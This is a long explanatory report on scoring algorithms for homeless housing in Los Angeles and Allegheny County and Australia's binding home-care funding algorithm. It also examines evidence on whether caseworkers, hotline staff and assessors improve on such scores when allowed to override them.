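If police detain Black homeless people more readily than white ones for the same behaviour, the question will raise Black applicants' scores and help them to get a flat. Its weight may look odd in a tool meant to reduce racial bias, because such a question can keep someone in jail when a judge is deciding on bail. The weight also means that the tool treats contact with the police as part of vulnerability.

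The improved figures come from the old interviews, which used the original questions. The team tried out the reworded version with 18 case managers and 49 clients, who mostly liked it. But the team didn't keep the clients' answers, so nobody yet knew whether the reworded questions predicted harm better or kept the racial gap small.

The team recommended that people who score 17 or more get priority for permanent supportive housing. Only about 5% of past clients would have reached that score, whereas more than 60% had scored high enough for priority under the VI-SPDAT. The gains in accuracy and fairness start to shrink below 17. The county housed about 8% of clients in supportive housing within a year, so even if everyone who scored 17 or more got a place, about three in eight places would go to people with lower scores.

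Los Angeles has since adopted the questionnaire. A flyer for staff, *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026), announced sessions in April 2026 and described the 19-question tool as the replacement for the VI-SPDAT for adults. It also said staff can use the tool to help connect a person to "the right type of housing", a use of vulnerability scores that the research team had warned against.

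City politicians seem to have misunderstood it in the same way. In July, a motion put to the Los Angeles City Council (2025) called the project a "new matching system" and requested an explanation of how it differed from the existing one. In December, Los Angeles City Council's *Housing and Homelessness Committee Report* (2025) still requested reports from city agencies on the project and on how the region sets priorities. If staff share the misunderstanding, they may use the new score to choose people's housing, as they did with the old one.

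### What changed when Allegheny County dropped the VI-SPDAT

Allegheny County replaced the interview with administrative records for most applicants, and Cheng and colleagues studied how the change affected Black and white applicants. They compared 6,542 assessments of single adults from January 2018 to March 2022, about two-thirds from before the switch in August 2020. They calculated AHA scores for both periods so they could compare people with the same predicted risk before and after the county began using the tool.

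The researchers counted an assessment as served if the person assessed enrolled in transitional housing, rapid rehousing or permanent supportive housing. Some who enrolled may not have moved into a flat yet.

The new tool changed which people the county helped. Before the switch, the AHA score had no significant relationship with who was served, once the researchers allowed for eligibility and other differences between applicants. Afterwards, each extra point was associated with about 35% higher odds of being served.

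It did not produce a detectable fall in the racial gap.

| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average VI-SPDAT score before the switch | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Average AHA score after the switch | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Served before | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Served after | 19.5% | 23.3% |

After the switch, Black applicants had the higher average score, but white applicants were still served more often. The gap in service was 3.1 percentage points before the switch and 3.8 after. The relative gap barely changed. Black applicants were served at 82% of the rate for white applicants before the switch and 84% after.

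The AHA may still have affected the gap. Among people with high scores, the estimates suggested a narrower gap but were too imprecise to rule out a wider one. The pandemic also complicates the comparison, because the county changed its programmes in 2020 to reduce the number of people without housing, and service rates rose for both groups. The researchers didn't compare the county with a similar one that kept the VI-SPDAT, so they couldn't fully separate the tool's effect from that of other changes that year.

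The researchers also had ties to the tool, which they disclosed. Rhema Vaithianathan led its development, Alexandra Chouldechova gave feedback on how the developers built and tested it, and Cameron Drayton had worked part-time as an intern for the county department that uses it. The department could comment on the paper before publication but couldn't block it. The main finding is easier to believe because the tool's developers would not have hoped for it.

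### How equal scores can leave unequal service

Much of the remaining gap involved the Alt-AHA, the questionnaire for people with little data in the county's records. After the switch, 24.5% of white applicants took it, compared with 11.8% of Black applicants. White applicants more often had poor data in those records. Staff said the reasons included low use of county services and not living in the county consistently.

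The second questionnaire, the Alt-AHA, gave those who took it another chance at a high score. Cheng and colleagues found no correlation between these applicants' two scores, so a low score on the AHA did not predict a low score on the Alt-AHA. People with AHA scores of 1 to 3 typically did better on the Alt-AHA. The county ranked 20.7% of white applicants by their Alt-AHA score, but only 8.0% of Black applicants.

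In the Alt-AHA group, 30.0% of white applicants and 15.4% of Black applicants were served. The study's figures imply that the gap among everyone else was only one or two percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

Part of the difference within the Alt-AHA group may be due to eligibility. After the researchers allowed for factors such as disability and chronic homelessness, Black applicants' odds of being served were still about half those of white applicants, but with fewer than 400 people, the result could have been due to chance. The county can't conclude from this that its questionnaire is biased, but it has good reason to look closely at who takes it.

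Eligibility rules can produce a racial gap in housing placements even when Black and white applicants have the same scores. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants in each group, with the same spread of scores and 200 high scorers. The county has 140 places and reserves them for high scorers who are chronically homeless. If 35% of the Black high scorers and 39% of the white ones are chronically homeless, close to the county's actual figures for all applicants, 70 Black and 78 white people qualify. Without anyone changing a score or considering race, a random draw among them would give about 66 places to Black applicants and 74 to white applicants.

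Whether that gap is unfair depends on the rule. Chronic homelessness may be a good reason to put someone first, but one of the managers interviewed in 2022 pointed out that people who go in and out of jail can have trouble establishing that status. If the police arrest one group more often, a rule about time spent homeless could disadvantage that group for reasons unrelated to need.

Giving each group the same share of places might not make their results equal either. Suppose two groups of 100 people compete for 100 flats. With a flat, 60% of people in either group stay out of homelessness. Without one, 40% of the first group do, but only 20% of the second. If each group gets 50 flats, 50 people in the first group stay out of homelessness and 40 in the second. To make the results equal, the agency would have to give the second group about 67 flats and the first group 33.

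The Los Angeles team showed mathematically that a housing system can't, in general, give racial groups both equal shares of housing and equal results. More accurate risk scores don't remove this conflict, so officials have to decide which kind of equality they want.

The choice may have little effect on overall results. The team simulated a system that assigned people to types of housing according to how much each type was likely to help them. The team forecast that the share of people who avoided a return to homelessness for two years would be at least 1.9 percentage points higher than under the actual assignments. Adding a rule that favoured minority groups, in either places or results, lowered that share by no more than 0.01 points. These forecasts depend on the same assumption about complete records as those by Kube, Das and Fowler.

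## Australia's home-care algorithm, which assessors may not overrule

American regions can decide how much weight to give a score, but Australian law makes the result binding for older people who need help at home. Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set how much ongoing funding a newly assessed person gets from Support at Home, the national home-care programme. Neither the assessor who interviews the person nor the assessment delegate, the official who makes the formal decision, can choose a different level.

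The algorithm is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire that assessors use across the country. Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law show that the algorithm is a fixed set of rules and regression equations, so the same answers produce the same level until the department changes the rules.

### From the interview to a funding level

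An assessor visits or phones the older person and asks about her health, mobility and circumstances. This can take up to three hours if her needs are complex. The assessor enters the answers in the IAT and, if needed, uses one or more of 11 validated instruments, which are short tests that researchers have checked to see whether they measure what they are supposed to. The instruments in the tool's 2023 trial included scales for incontinence and depression, a mobility test and two tests of memory and thinking, one for Indigenous Australians.

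The classification algorithm then works through three layers. Suppose Joan, who is 82, can no longer shower or cook on her own.

1. The first layer covers function, meaning what Joan can and can't do.
2. The second covers how well her needs are already being met, for example by a daughter who cooks for her.
3. The third covers "compounding factors", which make her care more complicated than that of someone with the same abilities and the same help.

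The law sets out only part of this calculation. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Consultation draft Aged Care Rules 2025* (2025) had a section defining the compounding factors for home support. But an official wrote in October 2025 that the final Rules specified the first two layers and left out the regression equations that make up the third. Joan therefore could not work out her own level from the Rules.

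The result places her in one of eight levels of ongoing funding, refers her to a separate scheme for people with lighter needs, or finds her ineligible for ongoing home support. Level 1 is worth A$10,731 a year and level 8 A$78,106, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, an expert commentary. A one-level mistake raises or lowers a person's funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, depending on where on the scale it falls. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026) also describes three short-term classifications, including one for restorative care and one for people with three months or less to live.

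People who already had a package under the previous programme moved to the new one without a new assessment, so GEN Aged Care Data's official data report, *Support at Home Program*, lists four "transitioned" levels beside the eight new ones. The algorithm sets funding for newcomers and for people who have been reassessed.

A separate algorithm puts people into priority categories, which affect how soon their funding starts. On 30 June 2026, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages and over 106,000 were still waiting for their approved level of help, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. If Joan gets a high funding level but a low priority, she may wait months for the care she has been approved for.

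Assessors can also type notes in free-text fields, but the notes don't affect Joan's funding level or priority. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reported that officials confirmed this at a Senate hearing in the first half of 2026. A note that Joan's daughter is about to move abroad can shape Joan's support plan, which sets out the services that would suit her. The move can affect her funding only if a scored question also covers it. Julia Atkinson, a department official, said it wasn't practical to feed the notes into the algorithm.

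Another official, Greg Pugh, told the hearing that about 24% of IAT assessments took place over the phone. An assessor on the phone can't watch Joan get out of a chair, so she has to rely more on what Joan says about herself. Assessors also had a queue of about 113,150 people in October 2025, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days, according to *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a page from the national audit office (ANAO).

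### How assessors lost the override

The department began developing prototypes in 2020, before a royal commission on aged care recommended a single assessment process in its final report of February 2021. In 2022, Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors tried the tool on actors playing older people. The assessors could override the tool's result.

A much larger trial, run mainly to gather data for a new classification system, began in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments in three months. The department has since cited those assessments as a reason to trust the algorithm, but data used to build a system are weak evidence that it works unless the builders set some aside for testing.

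The department hired Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, to review the trial data. The firm found that the two incontinence scales and the depression scale were each given to fewer than 3% of participants (fewer than about 660 people), probably, it thought, because few participants met the criteria for taking them. Assessors also made very little use of the memory and thinking tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them how important these tests were.

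Taylor Fry advised that a classification system meant for funding should first run for a period without directly affecting anyone's funding. Its opinion mainly concerned a system operating alongside funding assessments in 2024–25, possibly with a person still making the final decision. The review's scope did not include whether the system would work well enough to remove that person. Taylor Fry also urged the department not to rely on its opinion alone.

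The expert commentary describes another problem with how the tool was built. Experts looked at the answers and estimated how much support each person would need. The best method would have been to record what care people with different needs received, then check whether it led to good outcomes, but there is no public evidence that anyone did this. If the experts underestimated people's needs, even an algorithm that reproduced their estimates perfectly could give people too little support.

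Errors in the 11 instruments can also add up. If each instrument independently gave a wrong result for 5% of people, someone who took all 11 would have a 43% chance of at least one error. This figure overstates the risk of a wrong funding level, because most people take only some of the instruments and one error may not change the level. But an assessor who can see that a result is wrong cannot override the level it produces.

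Officials told the Senate that the government had decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. Early departmental guidance had nevertheless promised assessors an override, according to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. The department planned to call assessment organisations about the new limits on 31 October 2025, the day before they took effect. Its talking points for the calls said that if an assessor planned to recommend ongoing home support, the IAT's result "must be accepted", because section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 prescribed the criteria for each level and allowed no others.

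Two kinds of override remained:

- Assessors could recommend a short-term service, such as restorative care, end-of-life care or transition care.
- They could recommend residential care, permanent or short-term, as long as they weren't also recommending ongoing home support.

An assessor who thought level 3 was too low for Joan therefore couldn't recommend level 4, but could recommend a nursing home if she judged that Joan needed one. This is an odd result for a programme meant to help people stay at home. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the IAT, long waits and rising prices among several problems that may be undermining that aim.

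The override button stayed in the software, which prompted anyone who used it to give a reason. The department said it would monitor overrides and raise improper ones with assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts, though it promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first. First Nations people were not an exception, and assessors were told to consider culturally appropriate instruments instead.

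### The case for a fixed result

Pugh told senators that the old system had given people with similar needs very different results, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20–25% of home-care packages were approved at level 4, the highest level, but the share reached 60% in some jurisdictions. He also said that some people had been given more than they needed, and pointed to A$4 billion in unspent package funds.

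The gap between 20–25% and 60% is large enough to suggest that assessors were applying different standards, but it could also arise because some places may have older or sicker applicants. A comparison of people with similar answers in different regions would be better evidence.

People may have left the money unspent because they had more funding than they needed, or because they could not find anyone to provide the care. When critics complained of a more recent underspend of A$1.4 billion, Sam Rae, the aged care minister, blamed providers' limited capacity, according to Head Topics.

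The department has also argued that funding is limited, which gives it a reason to worry about generous overrides. Neighbouring levels differ by an average of about A$9,600 a year. Raising 5,000 people by one level each would therefore cost about A$48 million a year, enough to fund almost 4,500 people at level 1. Some of those 5,000 people might need the money more than the people who would otherwise get it, but an assessor who sees only her own clients can't compare the two groups.

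As with the VI-SPDAT, though, two assessors may record different answers for the same person. Pugh himself told the Senate that the IAT "is only as strong as the information entered into it". Removing the override makes those answers more important, because an assessor who records them inaccurately can't correct the result afterwards.

### What is left for the assessor to decide

At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked officials what the point of the assessment delegate was if the delegate couldn't change the result. Atkinson replied that the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. She said the assessor's decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the information accurately represents the person just assessed.

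A careful assessor can catch a wrong answer before it affects the result. Assessors also decide which instruments to use, write the support plan and advise people on available services. A delegate who finds an error after the decision can request a correction within 42 days. But none of these powers can fix a level that is wrong even though every answer is accurate.

So the score is the deciding step for both ongoing funding and priority. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile*, a French report on the Australian system, notes that assessors also can't replace the automated decision on whether someone is eligible for home support.

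### What the complaints and reviews show

Some of the strongest complaints concern people whose condition is getting worse quickly. One family told the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, that their mother had a progressive neurological disease and considerable needs but faced a wait of ten to eleven months. In April 2026, the motor neurone disease charity MND Australia called for an inquiry into the algorithm itself as well as the complaints about it (*Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm*). In June the government announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, but people with other fast-moving illnesses still depend on the general rules.

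Ageing Australia, which represents providers, said it had more than 150 examples of wrong results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers have a financial interest in larger packages, so outside clinicians would need to check the examples. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the system and has no obvious financial interest, said she felt "fury" that the system had become a prescriptive algorithm.

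People who disagree with their classification have 28 days after receiving the decision to ask the department to review it. At the Senate hearing, Pugh said the department had registered around 800 requests since 1 November 2025. It had finalised 181, of which 24 (13%) had led to a different decision.

By early June the total had reached 989 requests, of which the department had finalised 606. Liao reports the outcomes of most of them.

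| Position in early June 2026 | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Finalised, outcome not given | 65 |
| Not yet finalised | 383 |
| Total | 989 |

The department changed the decision in 22% of finalised requests and in 59% of the 224 requests where it either changed or affirmed the decision, but neither figure is the algorithm's error rate.

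People choose whether to ask for a review, and someone who is ill, isolated or unaware of the deadline may not ask even if her funding level is far too low. People who get too much funding have no reason to complain, so reviews provide almost no information about overfunding. The requests also cover assessment organisations' decisions in general, so some may not involve the funding algorithm.

A review may also change a decision because the assessor entered a wrong answer or the person supplied new medical evidence, rather than because the algorithm is faulty. An affirmed decision may mean only that the department applied its rules correctly. If the reviewer has to follow the same criteria as the assessor, the review can't correct a level that is wrong because the criteria are wrong.

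The number of requests rose about tenfold, from about 14 a month in 2024–25 (170 over the whole year) to about 140 a month in the first seven months of the new system. That is a good reason to investigate, although some of the increase may come from publicity or from anger about other parts of the reform, such as higher fees.

A blind review of a random sample would also cover people who never complained. If independent clinicians reassessed 400 people, their estimate of the error rate would be accurate to within about five percentage points. The department could also count how often assessors had objected to a result, a number officials couldn't give when senators asked for it.

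### The Ombudsman's findings

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, opened an investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the investigation and called for human oversight and accessible reviews. Anderson published his report on 26 October and concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably.

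Anderson's investigation didn't test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that Anderson said serious questions had been raised about the results, many of which were inappropriate. The findings are therefore much stronger evidence about how the department designed and supervised the system than about how many people have the wrong funding.

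The department defended its testing by citing the 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it said had informed changes to the algorithm. Anderson found that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays The Guardian's account, adds that there had been no meaningful consultation on the current model. The earlier work may have improved the tool's questions, but it couldn't show what would happen once assessors had to accept the algorithm's result.

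Anderson also found that the public couldn't see how answers produced results, and called the IAT a "technological black box". A year earlier, a department official had written that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. The official was referring to the model's simplicity, and Anderson to its secrecy. An expert could check the tool's regression equations, but would need access to them.

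The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the report came out. Anderson welcomed this but said it wasn't yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results. They could test this by calculating levels from anonymised assessments and comparing them with the levels the department had given.

Anderson also found that the department had failed to follow two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier automated government scheme that miscalculated debts. One was to explain automated decisions in plain language, provide a way to seek review, and publish the rules and algorithms behind them. The other was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions. The comparison with Robodebt is fair with respect to these safeguards, but it doesn't show that the IAT makes mistakes on a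 similar scale.

The department also supervised the assessors poorly. It hadn't checked that they all had the required clinical qualifications, or made sure that assessment organisations met the quality controls in their contracts. This weakens its argument for consistency, because the algorithm relies entirely on what the assessors enter. Anderson also criticised the department for making too little use of complaints to detect faults.

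He said the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the ...".

### The changes proposed and planned

The most important of Anderson's 10 recommendations was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases.

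That process, which dates from July 2026, lets assessors refer a case to the department if the funding level doesn't seem to match the person's needs. According to Liao, assessors can change the information that goes into the system, but the algorithm still sets the funding. The process can therefore correct wrong answers, but it probably can't make up for gaps in the questions. Anderson doubted that the process was enough.

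The government announced a further review route on 16 October, ten days before his report. This is probably the route for exceptional circumstances expected to open in January 2027. Its value will depend on whether the reviewer can choose a different level or can only correct the answers and rerun the algorithm. If "exceptional" means rare illnesses, the route could help people with fast-moving diseases but leave out many whose level is wrong for more ordinary reasons.

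Parliament has considered a broader change. The Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) reports that on 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, sponsored jointly by the Greens, the Coalition and Pocock. The bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result they believed had underestimated a person's needs or priority. It would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and give people assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believed the algorithm had got their case wrong. The bill had not become law by late October, when Anderson found that assessors still had no authority to replace a result.

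An override that could only raise a person's level would protect people from being given too little, but it would also increase spending or lengthen the queue. It wouldn't correct levels that were too high. Anderson's proposal appears broader, because a clinically inappropriate result can be either too high or too low.

The Senate committee examining Support at Home reached a similar conclusion in an interim report in November 2026. The terms of reference in the Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program* don't name the assessment tool, but the algorithms became one of the committee's main subjects. The report made 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override both the funding algorithm and the priority algorithm. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reports that the committee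 also wanted a review of how much older people pay towards their services.

The committee's support adds political weight to the Ombudsman's recommendation but little new evidence about how often the algorithm is wrong. The committee's chair, Penny Allman-Payne, belongs to the Greens, who had already co-sponsored the override bill.

The government has ordered an independent review of both the funding and priority mechanisms, which is more likely to provide an answer. The review is due to be published and tabled in Parliament in the first half of 2027. Anderson had called for an independent clinical evaluation, which would have to compare the algorithm's results with what clinicians find when they examine the same people. A review that only checked whether the software followed the Rules would not show whether those results match the clinicians' findings.

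## Whether human departures from the score improve allocation

Australia's Ombudsman and a Senate committee both want someone in the home-care system to be able to overrule the algorithm. That would improve results only if staff used the power well. A county worker in the United States described a typical case to Kuo and colleagues, in which a man goes to the emergency room every week for two years, then stops going, and outreach staff find that he has moved into a tent. The worker thought such a man's health had probably worsened, but a tool that relies on hospital records may rate him as safer.

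The case for letting a worker raise an applicant's score depends on four assumptions: she knows something relevant that the tool lacks, she notices when a score is wrong, she departs from the score mainly in those cases, and she doesn't add worse errors or prejudices of her own. The evidence is good for the first and patchy for the others.

### What workers know that the score misses

Kuo and colleagues interviewed 21 people in an unnamed American county: 4 county workers, 5 staff of non-profit services and 12 people who were or had been homeless. The county's technical reports on its housing score are long, so the researchers turned them into eight comic strips, each about one part of the design. Interviewees suggested their own design before they saw what the county had done.

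They named many facts that the county's records would miss. Free clinics and street medical teams don't track people's medical records. Someone fleeing a violent partner may give false details. Some people avoid hospitals because of how hospitals have treated them. One man went in severe pain and left after staff searched him for the third time. Records can also exaggerate need. County workers thought some people go to the emergency room to get out of the cold.

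These are good reasons to think staff have relevant information. They don't show that staff would predict harm better than the tool, because nobody compared staff forecasts with what happened to their clients.

Some of the interviewees' objections also rested on general theories rather than facts about one person. One service provider thought a 25-year-old woman newly on the street was in more danger than someone who had been homeless for years, though the younger woman would score near the bottom. A model trained on thousands of cases should normally settle such a question better than one worker can, but this one can't because it predicts only hospital visits, psychiatric stays and jail bookings, and an assault may lead to none of them.

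Part of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. Another provider said the tool seemed to measure "more financial cost to systems that have power" than harm to people. A worker who departs from the score for that reason is pursuing a different aim, not correcting a bad prediction. If the county agrees with her, it should change the tool for everyone instead of leaving each worker to adjust for her own clients.

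### Exceptions to simple rules in St. Louis

Before St. Louis, Missouri, adopted formal scoring, its caseworkers relied mostly on their own judgement. In *Discretionary Trees*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023) used records of 12,715 households that entered the city's homelessness services for the first time between 2007 and 2014. They first used decision trees with at most four levels of yes-or-no questions to check how well a few simple rules could reproduce the caseworkers' choices. One rule gave transitional housing to households headed by men who earned about $667 a month or less and either had called the hotline before or were under 23. They then tried a much more complex model on the same 34 facts about each household.

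| Service | AUC of simple rules | AUC of complex model |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency shelter | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Transitional housing | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Rapid rehousing | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Homelessness prevention | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The caseworkers were therefore consistent, even where their choices were too complicated for a short rule to describe. This should reassure anyone who worries that discretion is arbitrary, but it is less reassuring about fairness, because a caseworker who always sent men to one programme and women to another would also be consistent.

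The simple rules mispredicted 3,065 of 12,546 assignments, about a quarter, and the researchers treated these cases as caseworkers using their discretion. They examined 688 households that went to transitional housing, the more intensive service, when the rules predicted a shelter, and 749 that went to a shelter when the rules predicted transitional housing. They compared each group with 1,000 random groups of the same size for which the rules had made the same prediction.

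The households that caseworkers moved up to transitional housing stood to gain significantly more from it than the random groups did, but the households they moved down didn't stand to lose significantly more. Caseworkers seem to have picked out people whom transitional housing would help most, even though they had no forecasts to guide them.

Both groups also scored as less vulnerable than the random groups on an imitation of the VI-SPDAT that the researchers built from the records. Whether the caseworkers improved the allocation therefore depends on the aim. They did under an expected-benefit rule, because the people they moved up, like the imagined Ben, had more to gain. Under a vulnerability rule they did not, because they gave scarce places to people in less danger.

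The estimates of benefit come from a model, so, like Kube, Das and Fowler's forecasts, they may be wrong if staff acted on information that nobody recorded. The complex model could also predict most assignments from facts in the database, which suggests that many of the exceptions rested on those facts. A better tool might have made the same exceptions, so the study is weaker support for human judgement than it first appears.

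### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

Unlike staff in St. Louis, the hotline workers in Allegheny County who decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect have had a score since August 2016. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool rates each report from 1 to 20. For a time, a software fault gave the tool some wrong inputs, often zeros, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova recalculated the correct scores and checked whether the workers' decisions matched those better than the scores they had seen.

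The workers' decisions matched the correct scores better than the scores they were shown, though they had never seen the correct ones. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers sent an investigator in almost 60% of cases where the correct score was higher, and in about 30% of the others. The results of the investigations supported these choices. More than half of the investigated families whose displayed scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

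Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. When the score for a child's predicted risk of removal from home reached 18, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation. Workers investigated 66% of the reports that the tool flagged and 57% of those it flagged by mistake.

Workers may not have noticed anything wrong with the tool. A worker who read the family's history, listened to the call and barely glanced at the score would have produced much the same pattern. They can't all have ignored the score, because the investigation rate for reports with a true score in the flagged range rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards. But their own reading of the case may have protected families more than any suspicion of the score did.

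De-Arteaga and colleagues credit three conditions: workers could still open the original records, had time to inspect them, and had learned the job before the tool existed. Workers hired later may not do as well. The fault also left out information available elsewhere in the county's system, so the study can't show how staff handle facts that no record contains, like the move to a tent. Because the researchers used the correct score as their standard, they showed only that staff can make up for a broken tool, which is easier than improving on a working one.

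### Departures and the racial gap

Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues studied the same hotline in 2022 and concluded that workers had reduced racial disparities in the tool's results. The county then sent them corrected data because the first set had counted some children more than once. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated every calculation. The table shows the share of children the county investigated and the share it would have investigated if it had followed the tool alone.

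| | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Workers prevented most of the racial gap that following the tool alone would have created. They hardly changed the gap that existed before, so "reduce" is accurate only in comparison with a rule that the county never used. Under that rule, the county would also have investigated more children overall, which can widen a gap measured in percentage points. The gap was still smaller in relative terms when workers made the decisions. Black children would have been investigated at a rate 36% higher than white children under the tool alone, compared with 16% higher when workers used the tool.

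It is not known whether the workers' decisions were also more accurate. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right about 51.0% of children and the workers about 46.5%. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers, and the researchers withdrew any claim about which was better. A smaller racial gap might not be an improvement if some of the children whom workers left alone had needed help.

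An agency also can't assume that staff will always push in this direction. Kentucky judges who overrode a risk tool did so in ways that hurt Black defendants. And *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) points out that call workers at the Allegheny hotline have to offset the tool's bias on top of doing the job it was supposed to make easier.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

The best evidence that a score can help as advice comes from a trial in a large Colorado county that randomized whether child-protection teams could see a family's score. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, followed 4,681 children whose families entered the trial between November 2020 and March 2022. Each morning, teams of about five people went through the new reports, looked up records and talked until they all agreed on whether to investigate. For families in the treatment group, they could also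 see a score from 1 to 20 for a child's risk of entering foster care within two years.

The tool's designers and the county deliberately based it mainly on the family's history with the agency and left out the new allegation, so staff knew what they had to add. Staff didn't have to look at the score, but their notes show that they did in at least 73% of cases.

Children whose scores the teams could see had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries. If the tool had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower, a difference that would arise by chance about 5% of the time under the same assumption. Teams that saw the score investigated different children, but not more families or more high-scoring children. The children they did not investigate came to less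 harm than those not investigated by teams without the score.

Almost all the gains came in complicated cases, such as those whose notes expressed uncertainty. With the score, staff also wrote more about who had custody and what had recently changed. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved staff from piecing together the family's history, so they could give more attention to the new report. Staff may also have asked which families an investigation would help, while the tool predicted only which were at risk.

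The trial compared advice with no advice. It couldn't test staff judgement against following the score strictly, because the law requires an investigation of some reports however low the score is. Grimon and Mills simulated that comparison by supposing that the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the tool, children did slightly worse in the simulation than when teams used the score as they liked, though the difference could have been due to chance. This result holds unless investigations help far more than seems realistic. The county would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children if it had followed the score alone.

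The result comes from one trial and has modest statistical support. The researchers chose the six kinds of hospital visit in advance, but not how to combine them. They found no clear effect on repeat reports or removals from home, although the trial was too small to detect a moderate change in removals. The Centre for Social Data Analytics, which built the tool, also supplied the scores and did the random assignment. The result is still hard to dismiss, because hospital records are independent of both the tool and the agency.

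### From a hotline to a housing queue

Staff who screen reports of child abuse have discretion that most housing workers lack. They decide soon after a report arrives, with a new allegation to consider, and can usually choose whether to send it for investigation unless the law dictates the answer. A coordinated-entry worker scores someone months before a vacancy, and rules then determine who is referred for it.

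In a queue, every departure from the score also takes a place from somebody else. Suppose a worker learns that her client's risk of serious harm is 50%, although the score implies 30%. She moves her client ahead of the last person above the cut-off, whose score implies a risk of 40%. If his own caseworker knows something that puts his risk at 60%, the change does harm, even though the first worker was right about her client and couldn't have known about the other man. Child-protection agencies also have limited staff, but their teams at least see many of the competing cases.

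Hotline workers and housing caseworkers also have different motives. An investigation can distress a family, so a hotline worker has reasons both to order one and to hold back. A flat is almost always welcome, so a caseworker who wants her client housed has reason to raise his score but not to lower it. Scores that are too high will therefore go uncorrected, and the clients who have them also take up places.

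Hotline workers may also learn what an investigator found and adjust their judgement, while a housing worker may never hear what happened to a client who dropped off the list. The child-welfare studies are therefore good evidence that trained staff can improve on a score, but weak evidence that a particular housing agency's overrides do.

### Asking for special priority

One worker told Kuo and colleagues about filing a priority request for a man with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years and scored only 3. "I have to work really hard to be able to offer this person services," she said. She also said workers were "really not supposed to" use the second questionnaire when they disagreed with the first score.

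The request is a sensible safeguard for a case like his, but it favours people whose workers have the time and persistence to argue. If 40 people have misleadingly low scores and staff can make requests for only one in four, 10 get a second look, even if all 40 are equally ill. Kuo and colleagues don't report how many requests the county received or granted, so their study can't show whether the right people benefit.

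Workers also had to argue without knowing what the score already included. One said the developers had told her supervisor not to ask "what's in the sausage". Such a worker may count a hospital stay twice or fail to mention a fact the model lacks. The Colorado teams knew what their score was based on, which may be part of why they used it well.

Some of the workers' complaints were about the type of help people got rather than who came first, so raising a score can't resolve them. The workers said that people with a score of 10 sometimes got rapid rehousing because more of it was available, then had traumatic experiences in programmes that gave them too little support.

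### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that governments should stop treating human oversight as a safeguard unless they can show that it works. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* covers 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement.

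He argues, first, that most research finds people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London, for example, believed a facial recognition system's matches about three times as often as they were correct. Second, he argues that officials use the promise of human oversight to justify tools they would otherwise have to fix or abandon. The tools then stay flawed, and front-line workers take the blame for harm they had little chance of preventing.

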